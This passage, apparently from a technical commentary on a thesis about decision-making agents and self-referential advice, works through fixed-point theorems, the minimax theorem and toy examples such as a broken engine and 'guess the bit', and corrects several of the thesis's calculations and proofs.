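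A small change of wording does remove it. Let the claim be "if you try to fix the engine, your chance of success is at most one half". Tossing a coin to decide whether to try no longer helps, because the claim is now only about what happens when the agent tries. Suppose a plan involves trying some repair with probability t. In every world that the new claim allows, an attempt succeeds at most half the time, so it is worth at most 12.5. The whole plan is then worth at most

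20(1 − t) + 12.5t = 20 − 7.5t.

This is below 20 unless t is zero, so the agent pays. Spreading the attempts over several repairs does not help, since the bound applies to any mixture of them. The claim always leaves some world to believe in, because at most one repair can make up more than half of the attempts, and the claim excludes only the fault that repair would fix.

The unconditional claim "you have no chance of fixing the engine" also stops the agent from exploiting the coin toss, because it rules out the fault that any repair with a positive probability would fix, which makes that repair worthless. But if a plan gives some probability to all six repairs, one of them might work whatever the fault is. The claim is then false of that plan in every world, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The conditional wording avoids this problem and gives Dennis the result he wanted.

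### Why the strategy-referential agent cannot settle

Dennis suggests that people who say "you will not be able to fix it" want the listener to repeat the update until it no longer changes the plan, as with the four corrections above. He presents this as the idea behind the strategy-referential reading but warns that it has difficulties of its own. By this report's own calculation, the difficulty in this example is that Bayes' rule does not lead from the agent's prior to any fixed point.

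Under the original wording, with a chance of at most one half, the claim is true in every world if the agent will end up paying. The agent then keeps its prior, but with that prior it would rather drain the fuel, so it will not pay. If it will end up draining the fuel, the claim rules out water in the fuel. Draining it is then worthless, and the agent prefers to clear the air intake. If it settles on that, the claim rules out a blocked intake but allows water in the fuel again, because the agent is no longer going to drain it. The agent then wants to drain the fuel again.

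Randomising does not help. If the agent's final plan gives every repair a probability of one half or less, the claim excludes nothing and the agent keeps its prior. It then strictly prefers draining the fuel for certain, which contradicts the assumption. If the plan gives one repair a probability above one half, the claim excludes the fault for that repair, and the agent would rather not attempt it. The coin toss that was best on the agent-referential reading falls under the first case, so the agent keeps its prior and has no reason to toss the coin.

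The conditional wording fails on this reading for the same reason. An agent that is going to pay makes no attempt, so it learns nothing from the claim and is again confident in the first repair. If the agent is going to make an attempt, the claim either leaves its prior unchanged, in which case it wants to drain the fuel for certain, or rules out the fault that its most favoured repair would fix. The agent therefore abandons either kind of plan once it updates on the claim. In the philosophical puzzle Death in Damascus, a man who learns that Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses also rejects each option as soon as he settles on it.

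The exact probabilities matter little, as long as each world has one definite fault. If one fault has a probability above 80%, the argument above applies and there is no fixed point. Otherwise, the agent is willing to pay without advice. The strategy-referential claim therefore never gives an overconfident agent a stable reason to pay the mechanic, even though the advice was meant to provide one.

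The corrections ended with the agent paying because each update kept what the earlier ones had excluded. By the fourth correction, the agent had ruled out four faults based on claims about four plans it had since abandoned. The strategy-referential update starts from the original prior and uses only the claim about the final plan. If that plan is to pay, the claim gives the agent no reason to exclude anything.

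After the four corrections, the agent's final state satisfies the basic definition of a fixed point. The agent thinks the spark plug and the timing are equally likely to be at fault, so paying is its best response, and the claim is true of paying in both worlds. Dennis's existence theorem guarantees at least one such pair of a strategy and a belief for this claim, but an agent may not be able to reach one from its prior by Bayes' rule.

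## When the strategy-referential reading can be believed

On the strategy-referential reading, an agent can believe a claim only if the claim has a fixed point. Dennis proves that a large class of claims have one. His Theorem 4 states that if a claim F is closed and unilaterally consistent, then there are a strategy σ and a belief B such that

σ ∈ BR(B) and P(F(σ) | σ′) = 1 for every strategy σ′,

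where P stands for the probabilities in B, and F(σ) is the set of worlds in which the claim is true of σ. In words, σ is a best response to B, and the agent is certain that the claim is true of σ whichever strategy σ′ it considers.

A claim is unilaterally consistent if, for every strategy, it is true in at least one world. "You will cooperate" fails this condition in the prisoner's dilemma. In every world, it is true only of the strategy of cooperating with certainty, so the agent can make it false by defecting. Defecting always gains 1, so an optimal agent will defect and therefore cannot believe the claim.

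A claim is closed if, whenever it is true of every pair in a sequence (σ₁, w₁), (σ₂, w₂) and so on that converges to (σ, w), it is also true of (σ, w). Claims phrased with "at least" or "at most" are usually closed. "Your chance of success is below one half" is usually not, because it can be true at 49%, 49.9%, 49.99% and so on, but is false at the limit, 50%.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a fixed point. "You will defect" is not unilaterally consistent either, but an optimal agent in the prisoner's dilemma can still believe it.

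### The proof

The proof follows Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. Dennis considers only beliefs that give each world the same probability whatever strategy the agent is considering. Such a belief is a single probability distribution over worlds, written β here. He then defines a map G that takes a belief and a strategy, (β, σ), and returns a set of such pairs. A pair (β′, σ′) belongs to G(β, σ) if

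β′(F(σ)) = 1 and σ′ ∈ BR(β).

An agent with the new belief is certain that the claim is true of the old strategy, and the new strategy is a best response to the old belief. A pair (β, σ) is a fixed point in the sense the theorem needs if it belongs to its own set, (β, σ) ∈ G(β, σ). An agent with belief β is then certain that the claim is true of σ, and σ is a best response to β.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, published in 1941, gives conditions under which a map of this kind has such a pair. The map must send each point of a non-empty, compact and convex set to a non-empty, convex subset of that set. (In a finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its points.) The map must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of inputs and a corresponding sequence of outputs both converge, the limit of the outputs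 is an output for the limit of the inputs.

G(β, σ) is never empty. The agent has finitely many actions, so some strategy is always a best response to β. The claim is true of σ in at least one world, by unilateral consistency, and β′ can assign that world probability 1.

G(β, σ) is also convex. Any mixture of two best responses to β has the same expected utility as each of them, so it is also a best response. If two beliefs both assign probability 1 to the claim being true of σ, so does any mixture of them. The worlds in F(σ) need not form a convex set, because the agent can mix them by being unsure which one it is in.

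To show that the graph is closed, suppose that a sequence of inputs (βₙ, σₙ) converges to (β, σ) and corresponding outputs (β′ₙ, σ′ₙ) converge to (β′, σ′). Expected utility changes continuously with the strategy and the belief, so if no strategy beats σ′ₙ under βₙ for every n, then no strategy beats σ′ under β. For the beliefs, Dennis notes only that the result follows from F being closed. The missing step is that every world w in the support of β′ (roughly, the worlds to which it gives some weight) is the limit of worlds wₙ in the supports of the β′ₙ. The claim is true of σₙ in wₙ, so it is true of σ in w because F is closed.

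With these conditions in place, Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no way to find it, and applying G repeatedly may not work. For example, in "guess the bit" with the claim that the world is one of the worst for the agent's strategy, an agent might start by guessing 0 and believing the bit is 0. The first application of G keeps the guess and changes the belief to 1. The second changes the guess to 1, the third changes the belief back to 0, and the fourth changes the guess back to 0, which returns the agent to its starting point. These steps never reach the fixed point, where the agent guesses by tossing a fair coin and believes both values of the bit are equally likely. In general, computing a fixed point of the kind Kakutani's theorem guarantees is about as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

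### A gap in the proof and how to close it

Kakutani's original theorem applies to sets in finite-dimensional space, and Dennis writes that the domain of G is clearly such a set. This is true of the strategies, since each is a finite list of probabilities, but not of the beliefs. Even in "guess the bit", every probability q between 0 and 1 gives a different world. A belief is a distribution over that interval, and no fixed number of coordinates can describe every such distribution.

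The theorem is still correct, because mathematicians have extended Kakutani's result to infinite-dimensional spaces. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, Glicksberg (1952) covers the compact set with small neighbourhoods around finitely many points and applies Kakutani's theorem to the finite-dimensional set those points span. This gives an approximate fixed point. He then shrinks the neighbourhoods and uses the closed graph to show that the approximations lead to an exact fixed point. Ky Fan published the same extension that year. Glicksberg wanted the result for games in which each player chooses from an infinite compact set of actions and a mixed strategy is a probability measure on that set. A belief over worlds is also a probability measure, and his theorem covers G once we define convergence of beliefs as he does for mixed strategies.

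A more elementary repair, which does not appear in the thesis, uses only Kakutani's original theorem. Expected utility depends on a belief only through the average probability it gives to each value of the unknown parameter. Call this average m. It is a finite list of numbers, and a strategy is a best response to the belief exactly if it is a best response to m. Let C(σ) be the set of all averages of worlds in F(σ). One can then replace G with the map

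(m, σ) → C(σ) × BR(m),

which acts on a finite-dimensional set. Every average in C(σ) needs at most as many worlds as the parameter has values, by a standard result on convex sets (Carathéodory's theorem), and this is enough to show that the graph is closed. Kakutani's theorem gives a pair (m, σ) with m in C(σ) and σ a best response to m. To recover a belief, choose a few worlds in F(σ) whose average is m and weight them accordingly.

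This version also shows that the belief at the fixed point can be simple. In "guess the bit", the belief never has to include more than two worlds, although the agent could have been uncertain about infinitely many.

### Nash equilibrium as a self-referential claim

Dennis remarks that his own theorem would imply Nash's, because "my opponent plays an optimal response to my strategy" is a self-referential claim. In a two-player game, a world is a distribution over the opponent's actions, and the claim is true of (σ, w) if w is a best response to σ. The claim is unilaterally consistent because the opponent always has a best response, and it is closed because the payoffs are continuous. Theorem 4 then gives a strategy σ that is a best response to a belief β, where β assigns probability 1 to the opponent responding optimally to σ. If β spreads probability over several optimal responses, their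 average under β is also optimal. The strategy σ and that average are therefore best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

The remark refers to finite games with any number of players, but the argument does not carry over directly to three or more, because the other players would then have to respond optimally to each other as well as to the agent. Suppose two of them want to meet and can both go to the station or both go to the park. Each arrangement is an equilibrium between them. If the agent thinks the two arrangements are equally likely, then on average it believes that the others will always meet, with even odds of either place. No pair of independent strategies produces that pattern, so the average belief is not an equilibrium. A fixed point of the claim could therefore fail to be a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

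### A claim that no optimal agent can believe

Dennis shows what can go wrong without closedness by changing the worst-case claim in "guess the bit" in two steps. The original claim is that the world is one of the worst for the agent's strategy. The first step adds that chance plays no part, so the bit is definitely 0 or definitely 1. The second step adds that the bit is 0 whenever both values would be equally bad. The table shows the worlds each version allows.

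| Agent's chance of guessing 0 | One of the worst worlds | One of the worst, no chance involved | As before, with ties going to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Bit is 0 | Bit is 0 | Bit is 0 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Any world | Bit is 0 or bit is 1 | Bit is 0 |
| Above 1/2 | Bit is 1 | Bit is 1 | Bit is 1 |

The original claim has a fixed point at the coin toss. Ruling out chance excludes the world in which a fair coin sets the bit, but the agent can instead be equally confident in the two definite worlds. The average is the same, so tossing a coin is still a best response. The version without chance is also closed, and Theorem 4 applies to it.

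The final version has no fixed point. If the agent guesses 0 at most half the time, it must be certain that the bit is 0, and then it would rather always guess 0. If it guesses 0 more than half the time, it must be certain that the bit is 1, and then it would rather always guess 1. The claim is unilaterally consistent, since it allows exactly one world for every strategy, but it is not closed. The bit is 1 when the agent guesses 0 with probability 51%, 50.1% or 50.01%, but it is 0 in the limit at 50%.

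Dennis explains the failure by pointing out that an optimal agent can never be certain that a particular alternative is better than what it is doing. In the final version, the agent is always certain of this. In the previous version it is not, because an agent that tosses a coin knows that one of the definite guesses would be right but cannot tell which.

On the agent-referential reading, even the final version causes no trouble. The tie-breaking rule does not change the value of any strategy, so the agent tosses a coin, as it did with the original claim.

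Dennis calls the claim unnatural, and a little imprecision is enough to give it a fixed point. Suppose whatever sets the bit measures p with a slight random error. The probability that the bit is 0 then falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as p rises past one half, so at some p it must equal 1/2. At that p, every strategy is a best response, including the agent's own, so there is a fixed point. This variation is not in the thesis, but it suggests that claims about physical mechanisms will seldom lack a fixed point in the way the original claim does.

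### Sentences about their own probability

Sentences that refer to their own probability cause a similar problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If your probability at 10am is 80% or more, the claim is false and you should not have believed it. If it is below 80%, the claim is true and you should have been certain of it.

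Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, studies the sentence π, "The probability of π is not greater than 1/2." Someone who knows their own probability for π can see that π is true if that probability is 1/2 or less, and false if it is greater. This is the same pattern as in the final column of the table, with a degree of belief in place of the chance of guessing 0. Campbell-Moore notes that such sentences are closely connected to cases where someone's confidence that something will happen affects whether it does.

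An agent can therefore fail a basic test of good judgement whatever it believes. A person is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the sentences to which they give a probability of 70% are true. *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (Mahtani 2014) describes Caie's case of a group of similar sentences, each of which is true exactly if Annie gives it a probability below 50%. If she gives them all a probability below 50%, they are all true, and if she gives them all 50% or more, they are all false. The proportion that are true never matches her probability, so she cannot be calibrated. Bas van Fraassen's account of rationality relies on calibration, so it would count her as irrational whatever she did, which Caie considers an unwelcome result.

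Letting the agent be slightly imprecise about itself helps here too. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* discusses a sentence that is true if the agent gives it a probability of 29% and false if the agent gives it 30%. It solves this by letting the agent know its own probabilities only to within a tiny margin. The agent then gives the sentence almost exactly 30%, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly below the 30% threshold and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. A standard fixed-point theorem implies that such consistent probabilities exist, but as with Theorem 4, the argument does not show how to compute them.

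*Logical Induction* (2016) reaches a similar result for an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities for mathematical statements. The paper considers a sentence that is true exactly when the algorithm's future probability for it is below 0.5. On the supposition that this future probability will be exactly 0.5, the algorithm gives the sentence a very low probability. On the supposition that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the algorithm gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5.

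Other philosophers don't require a degree of belief to be a single number. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about such sentences, and represents this attitude with a range of probabilities. She also considers whether a new sentence about suspended judgement could bring the problem back, and argues that a rational agent can respond to it with indeterminate attitudes. Dennis's formalism has no such option, because opt takes precise beliefs and returns one strategy.

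This literature also contains a disagreement similar to the one between the two readings. According to *Self-referential probability*, Caie proposes that an agent should judge a possible degree of belief by its accuracy only in worlds that could be actual if she adopted it. This is close to the agent-referential reading, where each option has its own worlds. Campbell-Moore shows that the proposal can require probabilities that are incoherent or even negative. She suggests that the agent should instead use her current degrees of belief to judge the alternatives, which is closer to the strategy-referential reading. The analogy is loose because these agents choose beliefs, while Dennis's choose actions.

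### An agent that breaks ties the wrong way

Theorem 4 shows that some optimal agent can believe the claim, but a particular agent may never play the strategy in the fixed point. Dennis calls such agents stubborn. His example is again "guess the bit" with the original worst-case claim. At its fixed point, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every strategy is worth 1/2, and an agent that guesses 0 whenever the odds are even is as optimal as one that tosses a coin.

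The stubborn agent cannot believe the claim. If it thinks the bit is 0 with probability 1/2 or more, it guesses 0, and the claim then implies that the bit is 1. If it thinks 0 is less likely than 1, it guesses 1, and the claim implies that the bit is 0. Any program that always returns a definite action has this problem when the only fixed points involve randomising.

Nash equilibria that require a player to randomise have the same weakness, because the player would do equally well with any of the actions in the mixture. The problem does not arise when the agent strictly prefers the strategy in the fixed point. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gains 1 over cooperating, so every optimal agent can believe that its opponent will play the same strategy.

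A designer could have the agent toss a fair coin whenever the odds are even, but that only works for some claims. A counterexample, which is not in the thesis, is the claim that the bit is 1 if the agent guesses 0 more than 30% of the time and 0 if it guesses 0 less than 30% of the time, with any world allowed at exactly 30%. This claim is closed and unilaterally consistent. Its only fixed point has the agent guessing 0 exactly 30% of the time, again with even odds on the bit. An agent that always tosses a fair coin at even odds can therefore believe the original claim but not this one. Under the agent-referential reading, the agent has a positive reason to randomise in both cases, or at least to avoid a definite guess, because changing the probabilities changes the world it expects.

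### A fixed point that updating cannot reach

An agent may also be willing to play the fixed point but unable to reach the belief that supports it. The engine example had this problem, and Dennis gives a smaller example called "guess the bit or abstain". The agent can guess 0 or 1, or abstain. A right guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and abstaining earns 0.1. The agent's prior gives 99% to the world where the bit is definitely 0 and 1% to the world where a fair coin sets it. The agent then hears the claim "if you guess you will most likely guess the wrong bit".

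Dennis says that the prior favours guessing 1 and that abstaining is the only fixed point. Both statements are wrong for the numbers he prints. Under the prior, the bit is 0 with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × ½ = 99.5%,

so the agent should guess 0. And abstaining can never be a best response, because guessing at even odds earns 0.5 in every world. With these payoffs, an agent can even reach a fixed point by Bayes' rule. If it will guess 0, the claim excludes the world where the bit is definitely 0 and leaves the fair coin. All guesses are then worth 0.5, so guessing 0 remains a best response.

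The example works if a wrong guess costs 1. A guess with a probability s of being right is then worth

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1,

which beats abstaining only if s is above 55%. Under the prior, guessing 0 is worth 0.99, so the agent would guess without advice. If it knew that a fair coin had set the bit, any guess would be worth 0 and it would abstain. The next table shows what happens when the agent assumes that it will end up with each of the definite plans and updates on the claim about that plan.

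| Final plan | World the claim excludes | Probability that the bit is 0 afterward | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | Bit is definitely 0 | 50% | Abstain |
| Guess 1 | None | 99.5% | Guess 0 |
| Abstain | None | 99.5% | Guess 0 |

No plan is a best response to the belief it produces. Randomised plans fail as well, since the claim either leaves the prior unchanged, in which case the agent wants to guess 0 with probability 1, or leaves only the fair coin possible, in which case it wants to abstain with probability 1. Yet abstaining while certain that a fair coin set the bit is a fixed point, and the prior gives that world a probability of 1%. As with the engine, the obstacle is that the claim is true of abstaining in every world, so an agent that will abstain learns nothing from it.

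Even with the new payoffs, whether abstaining is the only strategy in a fixed point depends on how one formalizes the claim. The sentence begins "if you guess", but the formula in the thesis omits this condition and requires only that the overall chance of guessing right is at most 50%. If the bit is 0 with probability 55%, guessing 0 and abstaining are both worth 0.1, so any mixture of them is a best response. A plan that guesses 0 half the time and otherwise abstains has at most a 50% chance of guessing right in any world, so it satisfies the formula and is also part of a fixed point. If the formula includes the condition, the average value of guessing is at most 0 for any plan that guesses, so abstaining is the only possibility, as Dennis says. His prior does not lead to a fixed point under either version.

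The wording also matters on the agent-referential reading. With the condition, every guess is worth at most 0, so the agent abstains, as the adviser presumably wanted. Without the condition, the agent can use the coin-toss loophole from the engine example. Guessing 0 half the time and abstaining otherwise is worth 0.545, compared with 0.1 for abstaining.

### Contradictory claims that come true when believed

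Sometimes Bayes' rule does lead to a fixed point, but the adviser can choose which one by choosing what to say. In Dennis's "invest or safety", investing earns 2 in a good market and 0 in a bad one, and the safe option always earns 1. The agent assigns probability 1/3 to each of three worlds, in which the market is definitely good, definitely bad, or good with probability 1/2. Overall, a good market has probability 1/2, so both options have an expected payoff of 1.

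The agent might hear that the risky option pays out more often than the safe one protects against losses, or it might hear the reverse. Dennis gives formulas for both claims that are easier to read after some algebra. If g is the probability of a good market and r the probability that the agent invests, they come to

"risky pays": g + r > 1

"safe pays": g + r < 1.

No pair of strategy and world satisfies both "risky pays" and "safe pays". But if the agent accepts "risky pays" and will invest, then r = 1 and the claim excludes only the world where the market is definitely bad. A good market now has a probability of 3/4 and investing is worth 1.5, so the agent invests. If the agent accepts "safe pays" and will play safe, then r = 0 and the claim excludes only the world where the market is definitely good. Investing is then worth 0.5, so the agent plays safe.

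If the market is in fact good with probability one half, each claim is true of the agent that has accepted it, since g + r is 1.5 with "risky pays" and 0.5 with "safe pays". Dennis calls these claims self-fulfilling prophecies and concludes that advice is often self-confirming, although one constructed example cannot show how often.

Neither claim meets the conditions of Theorem 4. Neither is closed, because the inequalities are strict, and neither is unilaterally consistent. If the agent plays safe with certainty, "risky pays" is true only if g is greater than 1, and if it invests with certainty, "safe pays" is true only if g is negative. Replacing the strict inequalities with "at least" and "at most" would satisfy the theorem, but the example would no longer work. Neither claim would exclude any world at the strategy it is supposed to encourage, so the agent would remain indifferent, and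 the claims would no longer contradict each other when g + r equals 1.

The effect itself does not depend on this technical fault, as another pair of claims shows:

g + ¾r ≥ 1

g + ¾r ≤ ¾.

The claims "g + ¾r ≥ 1" and "g + ¾r ≤ ¾" do not come from the thesis. Each is closed and allows at least one world for every strategy, but no combination of strategy and world satisfies both. An agent that accepts the first claim and will invest excludes the definitely bad market, and one that accepts the second and will play safe excludes the definitely good one. The values of investing are again 1.5 and 0.5. If g is one half, each claim is true once the agent has acted on it.

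In Dennis's example, the prophecy does no harm, because investing and playing safe are equally good when g is one half. It does harm if the market in the uncertain world is good with probability 40% instead of 50%, and that world is the real one. Without advice, the agent puts the chance of a good market at about 47%, values investing at about 0.93, and correctly plays safe. After hearing "risky pays", it rules out the definitely bad market, raises its estimate of the chance of a good one to 70%, and expects 1.4 from investing. It invests, and its real expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. The advice is still true, because g + r is now 1.4. "Safe pays" would also have been true, and the agent would have received 1.

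## When the two readings recommend the same choice

Missing fixed points, stubborn agents and beliefs that updating cannot reach are problems only for the strategy-referential reading. Dennis therefore looks for conditions under which the simpler agent-referential reading gives an answer that a supporter of the other reading could accept. Theorem 5 states that it does if the claim is closed and unilaterally consistent and does not assist suboptimal strategies. He concludes that in many applications a designer can use the agent-referential reading without deciding which reading is correct.

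### Assisting a worse strategy

Let B be a belief that satisfies the claim on the agent-referential reading, so that for every strategy σ, B(σ) gives probability 1 to worlds in which the claim is true of σ. The claim assists σ against another strategy σ′ if

U(σ, B(σ)) < U(σ′, B(σ))

U(σ, B(σ′)) < U(σ′, B(σ′))

U(σ, B(σ)) > U(σ′, B(σ′)).

The first two inequalities mean that σ′ does better than σ both in the worlds the agent associates with σ and in those it associates with σ′. The third means that σ does better than σ′ when each is evaluated in the worlds the agent associates with it. (The thesis doesn't specify the worlds in the third line, but it does in the accompanying sentence.) So σ looks better only because the agent associates it with more favourable worlds.

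In the prisoner's dilemma, let σ be cooperation and σ′ be defection, with the claim that the opponent will play the same strategy. Against a cooperating opponent, cooperation earns 2 and defection earns 3. Against a defecting opponent, cooperation earns 0 and defection earns 1. When each strategy is played against itself, cooperation earns 2 and defection earns 1. All three inequalities hold, so the claim assists cooperation.

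These inequalities define a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The claim therefore assists cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, not only with Dennis's numbers.

A small generalisation that is not in the thesis shows when the two readings agree. Suppose the agent's own defection raises its utility by 1 and the opponent's defection lowers it by k. If the agent defects with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the agent's utility is p − kq plus a constant. On the agent-referential reading, q equals p, so the utility is (1 − k)p plus the constant. When k is below 1, the agent defects on both readings, so the claim doesn't change its choice. When k is above 1, as in Dennis's example, where it is 2, the agent cooperates on the agent-referential reading and defects on the strategy-referential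 one.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof is by contradiction. Let σ* be the strategy the agent chooses on the agent-referential reading, and suppose that no belief satisfying the claim for σ* makes σ* a best response. Then for each such belief, some other strategy does better.

Dennis next takes a single rival σ′ that beats σ* on all of these beliefs. He gives no argument for this step, and it needs one because different beliefs could favour different rivals. The minimax theorem justifies the step, since the average worlds of these beliefs form a compact, convex set and the rival's advantage is linear in both the rival and the average world. If each of these beliefs has a rival that beats σ*, the theorem implies that one rival beats σ* on all of them by at least some fixed amount c > 0.

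Now consider a strategy that nearly always follows σ* but occasionally follows the rival:

σ_ε = (1 − ε)σ* + εσ′.

For every ε above zero, σ_ε also beats σ* by at least εc on all beliefs that satisfy the claim for σ*. One of these beliefs is B(σ*), so the first inequality in the definition of assistance holds, with σ* as the possibly assisted strategy and σ_ε as the other. The third inequality also holds if σ* is strictly better than σ_ε when each is evaluated in its own worlds. Since the claim does not assist suboptimal strategies, the second inequality must then fail, which means that σ_ε does no better than σ* on B(σ_ε). The two strategies differ only in the small share that σ_ε gives to the rival σ′, so σ′ does no better than σ* on that belief either.

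As ε shrinks to zero, σ_ε approaches σ*. The average worlds of the beliefs B(σ_ε) lie in a compact set, so some sequence of them converges. Because the claim is closed, the limit is an average of worlds in which the claim is true of σ*. The rival does no better than σ* at any point in the sequence, so it does no better at the limit. This contradicts the assumption that the rival wins by at least c on every belief of this kind.

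In his version of the calculation, Dennis writes the mixture as pσ + (1 − p)σ′ and lets p approach 1, but he mistakenly multiplies the rival's advantage by p instead of 1 − p. The error doesn't affect the result, because the same factor appears on both sides and cancels.

### A tie that breaks the theorem

The proof works only if σ* is strictly better than the nearby mixtures. An agent-referential best response only has to be at least as good as them, and the theorem as printed is false when there are ties. The following counterexample is not in the thesis.

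Let an agent get 1 for defecting, plus 1 if the other player cooperates. This is the boundary case k = 1 from the generalisation above. Its utility is

U = p + (1 − q),

and the claim is again that the opponent will play the same strategy. On the agent-referential reading, q equals p and every strategy is worth exactly 1. No strategy can then be strictly better than another in its own worlds, so the third inequality never holds and the claim never assists a suboptimal strategy. It is also closed and unilaterally consistent, so it meets every condition of Theorem 5.

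Since all strategies tie, an optimal agent may cooperate. But cooperating is a dominated strategy, because it earns 1 less than defecting whatever the opponent does. No belief makes it a best response, so the strategy-referential reading can never support it.

Either of two changes repairs the theorem by restoring the step that failed. The first is to replace ">" with "≥" in the third inequality, so that a claim also counts as assisting σ if it only makes σ tie with an otherwise better strategy. The claim in the counterexample then assists cooperation, and the theorem no longer covers it. The second is to require that the agent-referential reading have a unique best strategy.

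### Which beliefs the condition covers

Dennis defines a claim as assisting suboptimal strategies if some belief that satisfies the claim assists them. Taken literally, this definition applies even to an empty claim. "Your opponent will either cooperate or defect" is always true, so every belief satisfies it, including one that links the agent's cooperation to the opponent's. Under this definition, the claim assists cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

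The proof uses only the belief B that the agent actually holds, so the three inequalities need to be checked only for that belief. An agent that begins with the same probabilities for every strategy still has them after hearing the empty claim. Nothing then supports cooperation, so the agent defects on both readings.

Even this version is stronger than the proof needs. Dennis cites Theorem 5 to argue that his agent-referential treatment of the broken engine also informs the strategy-referential one, but he does not check the theorem's condition, which fails here. Under one plan, the agent drains the fuel half the time and adjusts the timing half the time. Under another, the agent drains the fuel 60% of the time and otherwise pays the mechanic. The claim that the agent has at most an even chance of fixing the engine excludes nothing under the first plan, but it excludes water in the fuel under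 the second.

| Beliefs used | Drain 50%, adjust timing 50% | Drain 60%, pay 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the first plan | 11.25 | 21.5 |
| Those for the second plan | About 0.01 | 8 |
| Each plan's own | 11.25 | 8 |

The first plan is worse on both sets of beliefs but better on its own, so the claim assists it. But the agent would never choose either plan, and the proof compares the chosen strategy only with mixtures close to it. The theorem's conclusion still holds for the strategy the agent chooses, tossing a coin between draining the fuel and paying. If the agent were 80% sure there was water in the fuel, both options would be worth 20 and every other repair at most 5, so the coin toss would be a best response. The claim is also true of the coin toss in every world.

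### Compatible choices and reachable beliefs

The engine example also shows how weak the theorem's conclusion is. "Compatible with the strategy-referential reading" means that some belief satisfying the claim supports the choice, even if the agent has no way to reach that belief. Here the agent's prior probability of water in the fuel is 90%, and the claim gives an agent that will toss the coin no reason to lower this to 80%.

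"Guess the bit" is a smaller example. Suppose the agent assigns 60% probability to a world where the bit is definitely 0 and 40% to one where it is definitely 1, and then hears that the world is one of the worst for its strategy. On the agent-referential reading, it tosses a fair coin, as before. This choice is also compatible with the strategy-referential reading, because even odds on the two worlds would support it.

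But an agent that will toss a coin learns nothing from the claim, so it keeps its 60% and would rather guess 0 than toss the coin. The definite guesses are not fixed points either, so Bayes' rule never leads it to a stable plan. Only one of the readings gives this agent an answer, even though Theorem 5 applies.

The agent-referential reading can be undefined for claims that are not closed, although Dennis recommends it partly because he considers it always well defined. Suppose the engine claim is "below one half", as he words it in the text, rather than "at most one half". Draining the fuel with probability 49% and otherwise paying is then worth more than paying for certain, and the plan's value keeps rising as the probability approaches 50%. At exactly 50%, the claim excludes water in the fuel and the value drops to 10, so there is no best plan and no agent-referential choice.

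When a claim does assist a worse strategy, the two readings can agree only for some other reason. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explores one possibility for causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, since the agent cannot change the contents. But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, and an agent inside that simulation could cause the predictor to fill the box. The paper looks for reasonable beliefs about being in such a simulation that make causal decision theory recommend the policy an agent would pick in advance. This approach changes the agent's beliefs about where it is, while Dennis restricts the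 kind of claim the agent hears.

### The worst-case claim and the minimax theorem

For the claim "the world is one of the worst for your strategy", the two readings agree much more fully, because their agreement amounts to one of the oldest results in game theory. This connection is not in the thesis.

On the agent-referential reading, each strategy is worth whatever it earns in its worst world, so the agent picks a maximin strategy, one whose worst case is as good as possible. On the strategy-referential reading, a fixed point pairs a strategy σ with a belief that includes only the worst worlds for σ, and σ is a best response to that belief. The average of those worlds is also worst for σ, so one can model the world as an opponent that minimises the agent's utility. The fixed point is then a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

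The theorem that connects them, now known as the minimax theorem, goes back to von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"). It states that, in a finite zero-sum game where players can randomise,

max over σ of min over w of U(σ, w) = min over w of max over σ of U(σ, w).

The left side is the most the agent can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest ceiling the world can impose. Call their common value v. If σ* is a maximin strategy and w* is a world that imposes the lowest ceiling, then

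v = min over w of U(σ*, w) ≤ U(σ*, w*) ≤ max over σ of U(σ, w*) = v.

All the terms in this line must be equal. The first equality means that w* is one of the worst worlds for σ*, and the second means that σ* is a best response to w*. Every agent-referential choice therefore belongs to a fixed point of the strategy-referential reading.

The converse also holds, although it does not follow from Theorem 5. *Strictly Competitive Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, covers a class that includes zero-sum games. In these games every equilibrium is a pair of security strategies, the notes' term for strategies that maximize a player's worst-case payoff. So any fixed point of the worst-case claim gives the agent a maximin strategy, and all fixed points have the same value, v.

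The worst-case claim never assists a suboptimal strategy, even with the weak inequality. If σ does worse than σ′ in the worst world for σ′, then the worst case for σ is lower than the worst case for σ′. But the third inequality requires the worst case for σ to be at least as high. The repaired version of Theorem 5 therefore covers this claim in every finite decision problem.

Dennis's "biased guess the bit" shows how the theorem works when the payoffs are uneven. A correct guess of 0 earns 2, a correct guess of 1 earns 1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. If the agent guesses 0 with probability p, it expects 2p when the bit is 0 and 1 − p when the bit is 1. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 2/3. If the bit is 0 with probability q, guessing 0 earns an average of 2q and guessing 1 earns an average of 1 − q. The larger of these is lowest at q = 1/3,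 where both are 2/3. The agent guesses 0 only a third of the time on either reading, even though a correct guess of 0 earns more.

### Choosing among several fixed points

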